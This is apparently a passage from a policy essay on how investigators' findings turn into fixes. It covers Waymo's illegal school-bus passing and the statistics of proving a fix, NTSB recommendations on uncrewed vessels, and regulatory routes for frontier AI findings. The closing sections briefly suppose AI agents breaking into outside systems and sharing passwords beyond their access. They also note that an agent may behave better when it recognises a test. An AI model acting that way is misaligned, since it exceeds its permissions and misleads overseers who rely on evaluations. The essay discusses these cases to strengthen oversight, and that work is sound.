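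Some early reports that a fix failed are also weaker evidence than they seem. Austin's school district told NHTSA that five of its 19 recorded violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the fix that day, so some or all of the five may have involved cars that didn't have it yet. NHTSA avoided this problem by counting from the day the last car was updated. Wilson writes that all 19 violations followed the update, but the district's letter contradicts this.

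#### Waymo's reply

In reply to the query, Waymo said it had made "significant improvements" in how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March. If this is right, it is fairly strong evidence of progress. Austin's schools were open for about 20 weeks between the end of March and the start of the query. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo's cars would have illegally passed the district's buses about 30 times. If every violation led to a citation, 20 weeks without one would mean, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below 0.15 a week, a tenth of the earlier rate.

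But not every violation leads to a citation. Bot Mutiny could not explain why NHTSA's summary listed eight citations from Austin when the district had documented 19 violations. If only eight in 19 violations produce a citation, the upper limit rises to about 0.36 a week, which would still be a large improvement. The district's stop-arm cameras could resolve the uncertainty, because they record violations whether or not anyone issues a ticket.

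Waymo and NHTSA could both be right. Later updates may have solved the problem in the spring and made the cars much better, even if the November 2025 update was inadequate. Whether the November update worked still matters because Waymo said in December that it had made the company's cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). If that claim was wrong, investigators should ask what testing led the company to believe it.

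While the question was open, Austin's schools had asked Waymo to take the simpler precaution of not driving near schools when children were arriving or leaving. Wilson reports that Waymo declined. The NTSB also intends to make recommendations once it has found the probable cause of the Austin violations, so Waymo may have to respond to the board as well as NHTSA.

### How much evidence a fix needs

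The formula for replays also shows how much clean driving a fix needs. If a repaired system fails with probability p in each encounter with a school bus, the highest p still consistent with n clean, independent encounters, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3, so:

p ≈ 3/n

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. A single failure raises the number needed considerably.

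| Failures seen | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,000 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |

The encounters also have to be independent and varied. A car that meets the same bus at the same stop on 20 mornings has not passed 20 independent tests, and 30,000 encounters in dry weather are weak evidence of how it will handle snow. Someone must be able to detect the failures too. If bus cameras catch only half of them, the company needs about 60,000 encounters with no recorded failure.

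A fleet that meets 1,000 loading school buses a week would need 30 weeks, most of a school year, to collect the evidence. If its true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, one of its cars would pass a bus about every ten weeks. A fleet five times as large could collect the evidence in six weeks, but at the same failure rate, one of its cars would pass a bus about every two weeks. Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000, according to a Claims Journal headline, so a failure rate that regulators accept today may be too high in a few years.

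#### When the software changes again

A further update weakens the evidence, because the clean encounters were recorded with the old version. If the imaginary fleet has 1,000 encounters a week and gets new software every six weeks, it completes only 6,000 encounters on each version and never reaches 30,000. Six thousand clean encounters are enough to show a rate below 1 in 2,000.

A company could often reasonably argue that an update to an unrelated feature shouldn't reset the count, but Waymo's defect appeared when a change elsewhere in the software made a feature dangerous that had long been harmless.

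Replay can partly solve this. The company can save the recordings from its 30,000 encounters and run every new version on them before release. School bus encounters suit replay better than most drives because, if the old version correctly stayed still, the recorded images remain valid until the new version moves, and if it moves, it has failed the test.

The recordings can't show how the software will handle situations the fleet has never met, or what would happen if remote staff gave a different answer. A certifier could accept a clean replay as a reason to allow a release to a small part of the fleet, then require a certain number of clean encounters on the road before the rest of the fleet gets it. The company should report that number separately for each software version.

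### Uncrewed vessels

A certifier can amend a rule or permit only if one exists. According to GAO, Congress's audit agency, US maritime law generally requires or assumes a crew on board, so it fits uncrewed vessels poorly.

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat on Lake Erie hit a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) research vessel less than 16 feet long, and one person had a minor injury. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that only about a foot of the research vessel's hull showed above the water, that typical radar was unlikely to detect it and that it could not sound a warning. The research vessel was holding its position automatically but could not recognise or avoid traffic. A remote pilot ashore was monitoring it only passively.

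The motorboat's skipper had made mistakes too. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, writes that the boat's radar mast was folded down and that he never saw what he hit. But the NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations, issued on 27 October 2026, to organisations that could prevent the next collision:

| Recipient | What the board asked for |
|---|---|
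| Coast Guard | Set national standards for uncrewed vessels, covering visibility and collision avoidance |
| Coast Guard | Put those standards into federal regulations |
| NOAA | Require its vessels to be detectable by other boats in the area |
| NOAA | Test whether other boaters can detect them |
| NOAA | Match remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself, how it is operating and where |
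| SeaTrac Systems, the manufacturer | Make this model easier to notice, as far as practicable |

NOAA can act soonest, because it only has to change its own procedures. It could also refuse to buy vessels that fail its detection tests, which would put pressure on manufacturers long before any regulation did. But companies and universities with similar vessels don't have to follow NOAA's procedures.

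The Coast Guard could reach everyone, but it may be slow. It drafted guidance on autonomous vessels in September 2020 and has had a formal policy in draft since July 2021, but the NTSB noted that it had published neither. In June 2026 the Coast Guard published a work instruction on overseeing uncrewed and remote-controlled operations, which gives officials some guidance but isn't a national standard for the vessels. The NTSB asked for both standards and regulations, and if the Coast Guard never writes the standards, it will have nothing to put into the regulations.

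### Where findings about frontier AI could go

An investigator of an AI agent faces a similar gap because the United States and Britain don't certify general-purpose models. The quickest place to put a finding is the developer's safety framework, which sets out how the company will test its models and limit their dangers. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An investigator of the Hugging Face break-in could ask OpenAI to add its new 30-minute rule for serious alerts to its framework. OpenAI could still remove the rule later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

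A finding can also affect whether a company releases a model. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI itself set the standards, ran the tests and decided that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was ready in November. An outside investigator's finding would have more influence if the developer had agreed beforehand not to release a similar model until it had answered the finding in public.

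Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. AI has no equivalent today of the NTSB's follow-up, but an auditor could provide one by checking whether a developer had made the changes it promised after an incident. However, developers release new models every few months, so a yearly audit may come after the model involved is no longer in use.

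The EU's AI Office comes closest to being a certifier. It can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. But developers don't need its approval before releasing a model, so there is no approval test for an investigation's findings to change.

#### The pending American bills

Members of Congress have made three major AI proposals, none of which was law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The three regulators would have different powers to act on an investigator's findings.

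- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. This would suit findings best, because the regulator could add a test for the failure and apply it to every developer.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. The evaluators could see whether a company had carried out a fix. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
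- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model because of a finding, but would have no standard to amend so that the next developer avoided the same mistake.

The power to block a model is useful in an emergency but too drastic for most findings. If an investigation finds that agents share passwords when they shouldn't, the right response is probably a new test and better access controls. A regulator whose only power is to block models will usually not act on such a finding.

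Any of these bodies would still need evidence that a fix works. A developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that an agent breaks into outside systems in fewer than one run in 10,000. It could probably complete short runs within days, whereas a taxi fleet might need a school year for the same number of encounters. But an agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the certifier should also ask for results from monitored deployments, and ask again when the developer replaces the model.
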